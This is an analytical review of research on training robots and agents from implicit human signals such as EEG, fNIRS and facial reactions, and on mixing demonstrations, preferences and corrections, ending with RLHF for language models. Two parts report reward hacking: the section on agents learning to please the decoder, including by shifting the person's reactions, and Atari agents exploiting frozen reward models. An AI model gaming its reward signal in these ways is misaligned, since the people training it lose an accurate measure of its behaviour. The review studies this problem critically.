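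The task was to move a simulated arm around an obstacle to a target, which took 33 to 41 steps. An agent with only a sparse reward rarely found the target. An agent rewarded for getting closer failed every time, because the arm pressed towards the target and never went round the obstacle. Six people then taught the arm with live EEG. Each had 5 minutes of practice, 20 minutes of recording to train the decoder and 30 minutes of teaching. The method worked for four people. The decoders for the other two were right about 51% of the time, so their feedback was useless.

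### Replayed EEG and simulated arms

Two more recent papers use a harder task, in which a simulated seven-jointed arm must pick up an object and carry it past obstacles. During training, both replay the public recordings of 12 people who saw a real robot make mistakes, so nobody watched the simulated arm itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* describes one of these experiments again, with the same results, so it isn't a third piece of evidence.

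*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* compares three rewards. The sparse reward covers success and collisions. The dense reward adds points for staying close to an ideal path, and the EEG reward instead adds 1 − p to the sparse reward. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 0% of its attempts with the sparse reward, 54% with the dense reward and 39% with the EEG reward. The standard deviations for the last two are 45 and 39 percentage points, so the arm must have learned the task well in some runs and hardly at all in others.

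Kim and colleagues used the centred version of the reward and varied its weight. The table gives averages with standard deviations.

| Feedback weight α | Success rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

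The best weight raised the success rate by 0.15, but it's unclear how convincing that gain is because the paper doesn't give the number of training runs for this table. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.26 with five runs per row, or about 0.08 with 60 (five for each of the 12 people). Average collisions fell at only one of the four weights from 0.1 to 0.4 and rose at the other three, although the paper concludes that small and moderate weights reduced collisions.

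The two papers' results also support different weights for the EEG. The highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best in the first experiment, but a weight of 0.5 was worse than no feedback in the second. The experiments used different formulas and lengths of training, so there may be no single best weight.

A bigger problem is that the 12 people were reacting to another robot's actions. A program had to match their recorded responses to the simulated arm's movements, and neither paper explains how. If it played an "error" recording whenever the arm made a mistake, it must already have had a way to identify mistakes, which could have been used to train the agent directly. The EEG would then add only noise, and the experiments would measure how much decoder noise an agent can tolerate, which is still useful to know. If the program played the recordings in order regardless of what the arm did, they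 would contain no information about its behaviour. Training a control agent on shuffled recordings would help distinguish these possibilities.

For the same reason, replayed recordings can't support the claim that the arm learned people's unspoken preferences about how far to stay from obstacles. Poole and Lee distinguish an agent's aptitude, which includes how quickly it learns, from its alignment with what a person wants. These experiments test aptitude, because they score each arm against goals the programmers had written down.

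### Blood oxygen and the value target

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (July 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of ways to use a signal. It uses the Tufts fNIRS recordings from 21 people who watched a simulated arm pick up and place a cube, controlled the arm, or did both. Each recorded step contains the arm's state, its action, the reward and the person's brain signal, so the signal comes from someone who saw that action, unlike the replayed EEG. In the watching sessions, a program made about half of the actions poor.

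The researchers inserted these recorded steps into the training of a new agent. The baseline agent got the same steps without the brain signal, so any benefit from the extra examples of robot behaviour was common to every condition. The other agents used a decoder's output to adjust the reward, the value target, the replay priority or all of them:

adjusted value = (original value + confidence × class average) × scaling factor

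The class average is the typical value of that quantity for actions in the class the decoder picked, such as "optimal".

Agents learned fastest when the decoder adjusted the value target, alone or together with the other quantities. Adjusting the priority gave a modest but fairly consistent gain, and adjusting the reward gave little or none. Each curve averages five training runs.

The researchers suggest that the value target worked best because it affects the policy most directly. Another possible explanation is the formula. In its standard form, this task gives a reward of −1 at every step until the cube is in place. If the researchers kept that reward, good and bad actions nearly all earned −1, so the class averages were almost identical. With 70% confidence and a scaling factor of 1, an original reward of −1 becomes about −1.7 whichever class the decoder picks. Value estimates differ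 much more between classes. If good actions average −8 and bad ones −20, an original target of −10 becomes −15.6 when the decoder picks "good" and −24 when it picks "bad". The reward condition may therefore have failed more because of this formula than because of a general problem with using rewards, especially as EEG appeared to help through the reward in other studies.

The signal helped most when the recorded steps came at the very start of training, somewhat when they came once the agent was succeeding 20% of the time, and not at all when they came later. Agents also learned faster from the watching sessions than from the controlling sessions, probably because the volunteers were clumsy with the controller and some never got the cube to its goal. The two kinds of session therefore differed in recorded behaviour as well as in brain signals.

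To test whether the decoder's signal caused the gains, the researchers deliberately corrupted its output. As they added noise, the gains from adjusting the value target shrank towards the baseline, while the reward condition, which had shown no gains, stayed the same. This is good evidence that the decoder's output mattered, but it may not account for all of the gain. In the watching sessions, flipping the two-class output half the time, which makes the predicted class random, lowered the results to those of a three-class decoder. That decoder still beat the baseline in most of those conditions. Shifting the value targets of recorded actions may therefore help a little whatever the brain signal contains. The decoder's confidence might also have carried some information that the flips left intact.

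The decoders learned from all participants' data together, and their two-class scores of 0.67 to 0.72 resemble the Tufts team's earlier results when a decoder was tested on people whose data it had trained on. For new people watching or controlling this arm, the earlier scores were barely above chance, so a new user would probably give the agent a much weaker signal than the one in this experiment. The experiment also used an equal mix of good and bad actions, which makes the decoder's warnings more reliable than they would be if bad actions were rare. With a decoder that is 70% accurate, 70% of the actions it flags as bad are actually bad when the mix is equal, but only 11% would be if one action in 20 were bad.

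### Predicting the brain's response

Wearing an EEG cap throughout training is impractical, so some researchers record people once and train a network to predict how they would respond to new scenes. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG while people drove in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning. They measured the P3, a positive peak 300 to 500 milliseconds after the braking, which was larger when people had to brake themselves than when a program did it for them. They then trained a small network to predict from images of the road whether the response would be large. Its predictions were 82% accurate, and the agent lost up to one point per step according to them.

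This is the only experiment here that trains an agent and compares a brain-derived reward with both preference labels and demonstrations. The scores below are out of 100 and measure driving in a simulated town the agent hadn't trained in.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Starting from cloned human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
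| Reward from preference labels | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Reward from predicted brain responses | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The brain-derived reward clearly helped with emergency braking, but its advantage over preference labels is much less certain. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five training runs, the standard error is about 22 points for the 13-point gap in the braking task and about 13 points for the 8-point gap in the left-turn task.

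The human effort was not matched either. Three people spent about 10 hours labelling 2,000 pairs of clips, or 18 seconds per pair, compared with three to five seconds for Christiano and colleagues' contractors. The 20 drivers spent about 8 hours on the braking sessions alone, not counting the time needed to fit 64 electrodes. The researchers excluded another 12 recruits because they got motion sickness or weren't engaged enough in the driving. The paper doesn't say whether any of the drivers also labelled clips.

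It is also unclear how much the EEG contributed. A P3 reflects surprise and effort rather than disapproval, and here it followed sudden braking by the car in front. The network may have learned to recognize when that car is dangerously close. Zhuang and colleagues could test this by training the same network to predict closing speed, or the moment people pressed the brake, and using that prediction as the penalty.

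McDuff and Kapoor had applied a similar idea to pulse in *Visceral Machines* (2019). Their network learned to predict drivers' pulse responses from the view ahead, and its predictions served as an extra reward for a simulated car. The car learned faster and collided less often during training.

### Preferences decoded from readers

*Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) used EEG to train a language model to write positive film reviews. The study used existing recordings of 12 people who had read about 400 sentences from reviews and judged their sentiment. A decoder received each sentence and the EEG for each word, and learned to score positive sentences above neutral and negative ones. Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices as preference labels to train a small language model with DPO.

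The decoder picked the right sentence in 82.9% of pairs, compared with 79.3% for a version given only the text. Replacing the EEG with random numbers lowered accuracy to 75.4%, so the improvement didn't come just from having more inputs. As with the coffee clips, a stricter control would swap EEG recordings between sentences.

Human ratings were available for 47 of the sentences, enough to make 506 pairs. The researchers trained three language models on these pairs, using the EEG-assisted choices for the first, the human ratings for the second and the text-only choices for the third. The three performed about equally well. The EEG had improved the decoder slightly, but that advantage was hard to see in the language model trained on the EEG-assisted choices.

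"Preference" is also a loose term for what the decoder predicted, because its training labels gave each sentence's sentiment, not whether the reader liked it. The decoder needed those labels for training before it could replace any. The paper doesn't report whether the people who rated the 47 sentences were the same people who wore the caps.

### Facial reactions

Facial reactions are cheaper to record than brain signals. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi earn 6 points for each passenger and lose 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The volunteers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care how it did. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, whereas people in several earlier studies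 had known they were supposed to teach with their facial expressions.

The researchers first tested themselves by watching the recordings with the objects disguised and ranking the three objects by value. On average they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. Only the best of the six, who scored 78%, did significantly better than chance, so faces contain usable information, but it is easy to miss.

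A network then learned to estimate rewards from facial movements and head position. Its inputs didn't include what the taxi was doing, so it couldn't score well just by recognising a crash on the screen, as many brain decoders can. It used recorded reactions to rank the taxi's events and live reactions to improve the taxi's policy. It also transferred to judging a robot arm that sorted rubbish.

Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They expect implicit reactions to be less informative per minute than deliberate teaching, but see their advantage as requiring no extra effort from the person. This claim is more modest and more plausible than those in many papers on brain signals, and it holds best when the person would have been watching anyway.

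### Is an involuntary signal more honest?

People sometimes distort the feedback they give deliberately. Two raters in the cup-and-ball experiment gave the robot extra stars to encourage it, and others might rate a robot generously to be polite when its designer is in the room. People can't easily change the size of an error potential on purpose, so a neural signal should be less prone to this distortion.

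A sincere signal can still mislead the agent. Error potentials also depend on expectations, so someone who expects a robot to fail may hardly react when it does, and may react strongly when it succeeds. People can also control involuntary signals indirectly, by looking away or thinking about something else. Facial expressions are even easier to control deliberately. Cui and colleagues cite research that treats them as tools for influencing other people, which would make a frown at a robot partly a message and partly a reflex.

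It can also be useful for teachers to adjust their feedback deliberately. When a teacher praises a mediocre attempt because it is a step in the right direction, a suitable algorithm could learn from that intention, which an error potential can't convey.

Researchers could test whether decoded EEG responses are less easily distorted than button presses by paying some volunteers to favour one of two equally good robots. If only the button presses shifted towards that robot, the payment would have distorted the explicit feedback but not the EEG signal. If both shifted, the payment would have changed what the volunteers wanted or expected, and using EEG would not prevent the distortion.

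### Learning to please the decoder

An agent rewarded for a low decoded error probability will learn whatever lowers that probability, whether or not it makes fewer errors. Xu and colleagues found that their decoder caught 77% of errors in which the agent moved to a wrong square, but only 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed where it was. This gives the agent a small incentive to err by staying still rather than by moving. The arm that Kim and colleagues trained with the highest feedback weight had both the lowest success rate and the fewest collisions, which they attributed to excessive caution. This is the pattern one would expect, but the spread in collisions is so large that it could be chance.

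The agent could also change how the person responds. Error potentials are smaller when errors are common, so a robot that fails steadily may receive weaker penalties than one that fails occasionally. A decoder that looks for a response to a sudden event might miss smooth, gradual mistakes. An agent trained on facial expressions could learn to amuse people. Cui and colleagues describe work by Zadok and colleagues in which an agent learned to act in ways that raised the predicted chance of a person smiling. This improved its exploration, but taken too far, the same incentive would reward the agent for failing in entertaining ways.

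None of this requires an intention to deceive. Preference labels have the same weakness, as Lang and colleagues showed for judges who see only part of what happened, but a labeller who notices the trick can start marking it as bad. A person whose brain has stopped reacting may not know that the feedback has changed.

Experiments that replay recorded signals can't show whether an agent would gain reward by changing the person, because its actions can't affect signals that have already been recorded. A network that predicts brain responses from images also prevents the agent from influencing a person, but the agent can still look for scenes that the network misjudges. The best protection in these studies is to limit the signal's influence. Wang and colleagues use it only to train a first policy, and Xu and colleagues gradually reduce its weight. Both then rely on a task reward that a programmer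 has already written, so neither method works when human feedback is the only description of the task.

### The missing comparison with explicit feedback

Most of these papers present brain or body signals as less of a burden than pressing buttons, giving demonstrations or comparing clips. None reports training one agent on a person's decoded signals and another on the same person's deliberate feedback, with equal time for each.

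| Study | Signal | Source of the signal | Agent compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | EEG | Recorded before training and reused | No feedback |
| Wang and colleagues | EEG | Live | Sparse and distance-based rewards |
| *Aligning Humans and Robots* | EEG | Replayed from another robot | Sparse and dense rewards |
| Kim and colleagues | EEG | Replayed from another robot | Sparse reward |
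| *An offline approach* | fNIRS | Recorded with the inserted steps | Same steps without the signal |
| Zhuang and colleagues | EEG | Predicted from images | Labels from three people, cloned driving and others |
| Harada and Oseki | EEG with text | Recorded for another purpose | Human ratings and text alone |

Xu and colleagues measured how well a different group of people, anonymous online workers, labeled moves by hand. They asked the workers to press one key for each correct move in the maze and another for each wrong one. Even after the researchers removed workers who had responded to fewer than half of the moves, the rest labeled the moves poorly.

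| Judge | Time per move | Correct moves recognised | Errors recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 1.5 seconds | 74% | 53% |
| Online workers | 1 second | 70% | 53% |
| Online workers | 0.5 seconds | 56% | 22% |
| EEG decoder | 1.5 seconds | 70% | 73% |

The researchers conclude that error potentials are better than manual labelling. EEG caught more errors at 1.5 seconds per move, but the comparison was uneven. The EEG participants were laboratory volunteers, whereas the workers who labelled manually were unsupervised and had to press a key for every move. Most workers said they needed 1.5 to 3 seconds per move, or longer. Asking them to press a single key, and only for mistakes, would have been easier and closer to what the decoder does. The case for EEG could be strongest at half a second per move, where the workers' performance fell sharply, but the researchers didn't record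 EEG at that speed.

A fair experiment would have the same volunteers teach three new agents for an hour each, in random order. They would teach one while wearing a cap that records their brain signals, and the hour would include fitting and calibrating the cap. They would teach another by pressing a key whenever they saw a mistake, and the third by controlling it themselves. An independent test would then measure how well each agent performed.

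EEG would probably struggle on tasks like these. Wang and colleagues needed 55 minutes from each person, not counting setup, to teach an arm a path of about 40 steps. Someone pressing one arrow key per second could have demonstrated that path about 80 times in that time. The researchers also trained the decoder using a path-finding program that had already worked out the right moves.

Many of these papers are motivated by people who can't press keys quickly or at all, and the trade-offs are different for them. But the volunteers whose signals trained these agents were almost all healthy young adults. For a person with severe paralysis, the useful comparison is with the slow switch or eye-tracker they already use, and the time it takes to fit the cap each day may matter more than the speed of each reading.

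## Experiments that add a second channel

The most direct way to measure what a second channel adds is to train some agents on one channel and others on two, with the same total human effort for each agent. Under the invented timings from the coffee task, a teacher can produce 40 preference labels, 20 demonstrations, or 20 labels and 10 demonstrations in ten minutes. If the mixture beats both 40 labels and 20 demonstrations, each channel has supplied something that more of the other would not have. If the mixture beats only the weaker of the two, the result shows little, because the teacher could have spent all ten minutes on the stronger one.

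Few experiments keep human effort equal when they add a second channel. Most keep the number of interactions or robot movements equal instead, and some add the second channel on top of the first. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) comes closest because it plots agents' scores against total human hours, but a program supplied most of the labels. Another way to keep effort equal is to add information that people produce anyway, such as how long they take to answer a question.

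### Labels and demonstrations in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues combined the channels in three stages:

1. An expert game tester played each of nine games for between 12 and 84 minutes, and the agent learned to imitate the recordings.
2. A person or a program compared 1.7-second clips of the agent's play, and a reward model learned from the answers.
3. The agent practised for 50 million steps to maximise the predicted reward, while new labels kept arriving.

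Throughout training, an extra loss term pushed the agent to value the tester's actions above the alternatives. The largest set contained 6,800 labels, which would take a person about nine hours at the researchers' estimated rate of 750 an hour.

The table gives average game scores with all 6,800 labels. The scores in the last column also use extra labels, which the program created by treating the tester's clips as better than the agent's early ones.

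| Game | Demonstration time | Tester | Labels only | Labels and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 min | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 12 min | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 37 min | 71,023 | No gain from more labels | 35,000 |
| Q*bert | 84 min | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 43 min | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Pong | 20 min | −8 | 19 | 19 |
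| Breakout | 12 min | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 47 min | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 64 min | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped greatly in the first four games, including the three that the researchers chose because they are hard to explore (Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero). Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Q*bert, demonstrations plus 1,133 labels beat 6,800 labels alone, with about 2.9 hours of human time instead of 9.1. In Montezuma's Revenge, 20 minutes of play achieved what nine hours of labelling couldn't.

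Demonstrations made the agent worse in Enduro because the tester drove poorly and the extra loss term kept pulling the agent back towards that driving. When the researchers gradually removed the term, the agent improved in Enduro but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Imitation helped in those two games, so whether to keep the term depends on how good the demonstrator is.

Adding labels to demonstrations also raised scores above those of pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six games even the smallest number of labels was enough. But using both also takes more effort, because the labels would have taken another 1.5 to 9 hours. No agent was trained on nine hours of demonstrations alone. Extra demonstrations might not have helped much, since agents trained with labels and only half the demonstrations scored about as well as those trained with labels and all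 of them.

Labels collected throughout training could mark new exploits as bad before they took over, which recordings of good play probably couldn't do. When the researchers instead froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them, the agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye exploited flaws in the models. Their predicted rewards rose sharply while their game scores collapsed.

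The calculation in hours depends on the program's labels, because real people supplied labels only for agents that also had demonstrations. In most games, people's labels worked about as well as the program's, but they were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive. The calculation also leaves out the time the tester spent becoming an expert, so it would look less favourable for a task that people must learn before demonstrating.

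### One demonstration, then chosen questions

Nobody wants to answer 6,800 questions about a household robot. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, developed a method called DemPref that needs far fewer, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* extends it. DemPref saves labels by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from an obstacle, so it only has to learn a few weights:

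1. The person gives a demonstration, and the program assigns more probability to weights under which that demonstration scores well. A low β allows for clumsy control.
2. The program looks for the pair of trajectories that would make the most useful question.
3. The person picks one, and the program updates the probabilities.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until no question is worth its cost.

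The extended version values a question as

uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty − cost

where the uncertainties are in bits. The original version considered only whether the program could predict the answer. By that standard, showing the same trajectory twice is an ideal question, because the answer is a coin toss. Subtracting the person's own uncertainty reduces its value to zero.

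For example, in the coffee task, the person's goal is equally likely to be speed only, protecting the laptop, or protecting both the laptop and the neighbour. A person who wants to protect the laptop demonstrates the long route. With β = 0.2 for demonstrations, this raises the probability of the correct goal from 33% to 47%. If there is no penalty for asking questions and β is 1 for comparisons, the best question compares the short route with the wide detour. The person picks the detour, which raises the probability to 65% and nearly rules out speed only as the goal. The best question then compares the long route with the detour. The person picks the long route, which raises the probability to 97%.

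In simulations, one demonstration and 10 questions taught a driving task as well as 30 questions alone. The same combination matched 35 questions for a lunar lander and 20 for a robot arm. One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 questions, or roughly three to six minutes of answering at 15 seconds each. Even a slow demonstration would be worth the time, but a planning program generated these demonstrations, and people may not perform as well.

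For the robot arm, the program learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. The researchers blame poor demonstrations in this task, which made the program confident in the wrong weights. Giving the demonstration before the questions was consistently but only slightly better than giving it afterwards, in line with a proof in the paper.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used one system that learned from five demonstrations, given by keyboard, and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 questions. People judged that the robot did the task better with the second system, and they preferred that system for future use (p = 0.02 for both), but they didn't find it significantly easier to use. Many had struggled with the keyboard, and the robot trained only on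 demonstrations often made no attempt to reach the goal. In several cases it had learned to avoid the block so strongly that it didn't approach the goal when the block was closer to the robot than in training.

The researchers chose these numbers of demonstrations and questions because a simulated learner did about equally well with either package. The gap appeared only with real people, which suggests that their demonstrations were worse than the simulated ones. However, the two packages did not take people the same amount of time, as generating the 15 questions alone took about 11 minutes. The experiment also had no group that answered questions without demonstrating. The results support replacing four clumsy demonstrations with 15 questions, but the gap might have been narrower if people had spent those 11 minutes practising with the keyboard.

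In a separate experiment, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* compared the two ways of choosing questions. People found the extended version's questions significantly easier on all three tasks. They also preferred the resulting behaviour on the two tasks where the researchers asked about it.

Palan and colleagues also reused the demonstration by including it as a third option in each question, and the person ranked all three. If the person preferred a new trajectory, it replaced the demonstration in the next question. In simulations this helped most when the demonstration was poor, since the program could easily find something better.

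### Six lessons divided between three channels

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* drops the assumption that the features are known. The method makes slightly altered copies of a person's demonstration or correction, then trains a reward model to score the original above the copies. For preferences, it trains the model to score trajectories higher when the person ranked them higher. The robot then plans the trajectory with the highest predicted reward.

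Mehta and Losey first tested this with 15 simulated people who taught two versions of the coffee task. Each learner got six interactions, either six of one type, three each of two types, or two each of all three. Learners given all three types had significantly lower regret than all the others, so their final routes were closest to the best one.

Part of that advantage may come from timing. The simulated people gave all their demonstrations before the robot had learned anything, whereas each correction responded to the robot's latest attempt. Mehta and Losey suggest that this is why six corrections worked better than six demonstrations. But timing can't explain all of it, because the mixture also beat six corrections. A useful extra group would give demonstrations one at a time and watch the robot after each.

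The same number of interactions can also take different amounts of time, depending on their type. If a correction takes 10 seconds and the other timings from the coffee task apply, the mixture takes 110 seconds, six demonstrations take 180 and six corrections take 60. The mixture would then have outperformed demonstrations with less human time, but it would have used nearly twice as much as corrections.

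In the second experiment, 15 people taught a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks. The mixture had the lowest average regret in all three, but the researchers compared it with different learning algorithms, not with single-channel versions of their own. Its advantage could therefore have come from mixing feedback, from a better algorithm, or from both. People didn't rate the mixture as significantly easier to use.

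Two of the rival algorithms allowed corrections, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far off that the volunteers kept demonstrating the whole task. Their choices suggest that corrections become a useful second channel only once the robot is nearly right.

### Six extra controls for a minigolf robot

Beierling and colleagues tested a much larger set of options. They asked 33 people with no experience of the robot to teach its arm to hit a minigolf ball straight into a hole. Each person watched 40 pairs of movements. Fifteen people could only give preferences, by clicking the heart beside one movement, both or neither. The other 18 had the hearts plus six other controls.

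| Control | Effect on the robot | Correlation with hits |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Treated a movement as a model for the next ones | None found |
| Correction | Moved away from an unwanted movement | −0.07 |
| Demonstration | Started again from a movement made by hand | Too rarely used |
| Exploration slider | Varied its movements more or less | −0.21 |
| Speed slider | Sped up or slowed down every movement | 0.24 |
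| Save point | Returned to an earlier movement | None found |

With all the controls, the median person got 26.5 hits in 80 movements, compared with 5 for preferences alone (p = 0.001). The first hit came after an average of 18 movements instead of 35, although this difference could be chance (p = 0.08). People with more controls also rated their satisfaction with the system higher, at an average of 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.3.

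Only two people completed a demonstration, so demonstrations can't explain the improvement. Beierling and colleagues suggest that people found the robot intimidating, wanted to avoid the effort or didn't see what a demonstration would add. The researchers themselves could teach the task in fewer than 20 movements with a strategy that included demonstrations. Demonstrations may therefore help people who know when to use them.

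The speed and exploration controls, which had the clearest links to success, change the robot's settings rather than tell it which behaviour is better. The learning algorithm didn't adjust the overall speed, and the ball needed a fast enough swing to reach the hole. Someone who could only give hearts could favour harder hits when they appeared, but couldn't raise the speed directly. Much of the gain may therefore have come from direct control. The researchers could check this by giving the preference group both sliders.

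The correlations are weak, and they are hard to interpret because people decided when to use each control. Some probably reduced exploration because the robot had just succeeded. Guidance was among the most popular controls, but it had no measurable link with hits, perhaps because its effects came later. Both groups saw the same number of movements, but the people with more controls had more to decide after each pair and may have spent longer doing so.

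### Learning from actions people take anyway

People working alongside a robot reveal their preferences even when they aren't teaching it. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a pizza-making task in which a robot passes ingredients to a person, who puts them on the pizza. The person can press a button to approve or reject the robot's actions. The program also treats each of the person's own actions as a noisy choice from the available actions, using the standard formula. If someone puts the cheese on before the sauce, the program infers that the robot should bring the cheese first. This implicit feedback requires no sensors on the person, unlike EEG.

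Candon and colleagues simulated 100 collaborations of ten pizzas each, then recorded 21 people making three pizzas each. The volunteers had picked their preferences from a list, so the researchers knew what the correct preferences were. The table gives the error in the learned preferences and the share of actions in which a robot using those preferences would differ from what the person wanted.

| Feedback | Error in simulation | Error with people | Conflicting actions, with people |
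|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| Person's own actions | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

The combination was clearly better in simulation, but with people the differences in error were only a trend (p = 0.07). The design is still unusually good for measuring the value of a second channel, because people had to make the pizza anyway. Using their actions as well as their button presses therefore took no extra effort from them, and it appeared to help. Pressing the buttons did take extra effort, and a robot trained on both signals would have made slightly more conflicting choices than one trained on actions alone.

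The method assumes that people want the robot to follow the same preferences that guide their own actions. That seems reasonable for the order of ingredients, but somebody might keep their own side of the table clear and still want the robot to bring everything at once.

### What a slow answer reveals

Response times are even easier to collect, because a program only has to record when the person clicks. People tend to answer quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem close. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this pattern to estimate how strong a preference is. The method applies to repeated choices between options whose value is a weighted sum of features, not to tasks like robot control that involve learning long sequences of actions.

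It relies on a diffusion model of decisions, in which evidence builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold for one option. In the simplest version, let d be the difference in reward between the options and a the threshold, and count a choice as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. Then

average choice = tanh(a·d)

average decision time = (a/d) · tanh(a·d)

Dividing the average choice by the average time gives d/a. The average choice hardly changes once a preference is strong, but this ratio keeps growing with d.

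Suppose one person has c = 10 in the coffee task and another has c = 20. Both would almost always pick the long route over the short one, so their labels would look identical. But the reward differences are 17 and 37 points, so the model predicts that the second person will decide about 2.2 times as fast.

This calculation requires clean timings. Recorded times also include the time it takes to see the options and press a button, and a person may answer slowly because they are tired or distracted. Video clips add another problem, because viewers can decide before the clip ends. These effects could easily hide a difference of milliseconds between two strong preferences.

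### When a second channel adds nothing

A second channel can repeat what the first has already shown. A perfect demonstration of the long coffee route and an error-free preference for it over the short route both show that c is above 1.5. In the DemPref example, the program gave the correct goal a probability of 97% using the demonstration and the two answers, and would have given it 94% using the answers alone. A demonstration can add more in a larger task, because a few questions can't cover all the possible goals.

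Channels can also share errors. If the person can't tell that the arm is dripping coffee, none of their feedback will reveal it. Agreement between channels can mislead the learner. Suppose two channels are each right 80% of the time about whether a route is acceptable, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the channels' errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, they are still right only 80% of the time when they agree, but a program that assumes independence will calculate 94%.

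The wrong β can make a second channel harmful. Suppose the person is equally likely to care only about speed or to want to protect the laptop. They prefer the long route to the short one, which raises the probability of the latter to 95%. Then they fumble the controls and demonstrate the short route.

| What the program uses | Probability of the correct goal |
|---|---|
| Comparison only | 95% |
| Comparison and demonstration, assumed β = 1 for both | 12% |
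| Comparison and demonstration, assumed β = 0.1 for the demonstration | 92% |

Candon and colleagues found the same problem in simulation. Assuming the wrong β for a person's actions significantly increased the error, especially when the program treated an erratic simulated person as reliable. For the experiment with people, they used a practice pizza to estimate a separate β for each person's actions and button presses. Such calibration can protect the learner from an unreliable channel, but it takes human time, which must be included when comparing methods at equal human effort.

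## Which channels train language models and robots in practice

Companies that build language models and robots routinely combine demonstrations with judgments, usually in that order. Because they choose the mixture to get a working product, their results rarely show how much each channel contributes.

### Language models: written answers, then rankings

The usual sequence for language models became well known through InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps:

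1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, is behavioural cloning applied to text. It used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model to earn a high predicted reward on 31,000 prompts, which needed no human answers or labels.

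Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise preference labels from one reading of the prompt. But the pairs overlap, and when the researchers shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented the overfitting.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and to those of a model trained only on demonstrations in 73%. The second figure is a better measure of what the rankings added, but InstructGPT also had the benefit of the extra human work that went into them. The other model wasn't given additional demonstrations that took the same number of hours to write.

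Contractors' approval was also both the training target and the main measure of InstructGPT's performance. Contractors who had supplied no training data favoured the model at about the same rate as those who had, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of the people who trained it. Separately, reward models correctly predicted 70% of the choices by contractors outside their training data, close to the 73% rate at which contractors agreed with each other. These results don't rule out blind spots that the contractors shared.

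### Cheaper judges

Developers now have two cheaper alternatives to human labels. In AI feedback, another language model compares the answers. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer or run the code.

Preference labels and written answers cost several hundred times as much from people as from GPT-4o. For *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) paid about a tenth of a cent for each GPT-4o preference label, and they cite another team that paid 67 cents for each human one. A written answer cost them about a quarter of a cent from GPT-4o, against an estimated 50 cents to a dollar from a person. These prices date from early 2025 or before and cover different tasks, but GPT-4o would still be much cheaper even if the figures were well off.

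Before releasing its R1 model in January 2025, DeepSeek trained an experimental version without demonstrations, using automatic checks to reward correct final answers and adherence to a set format. The model's reasoning improved greatly, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore started training the released version on several thousand worked examples. It later added reward models trained on preferences, because a program can't check whether an answer is helpful.

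Human feedback thus seems most useful where no automatic check exists, but it is hard to establish how much of it the leading developers still buy. Raghavendra and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose what they pay for annotation. AI feedback also depends on people, because a model that judges answers applies standards it learned from human text and labels or received as written instructions. It therefore can't reveal a human preference that appears in none of these sources.

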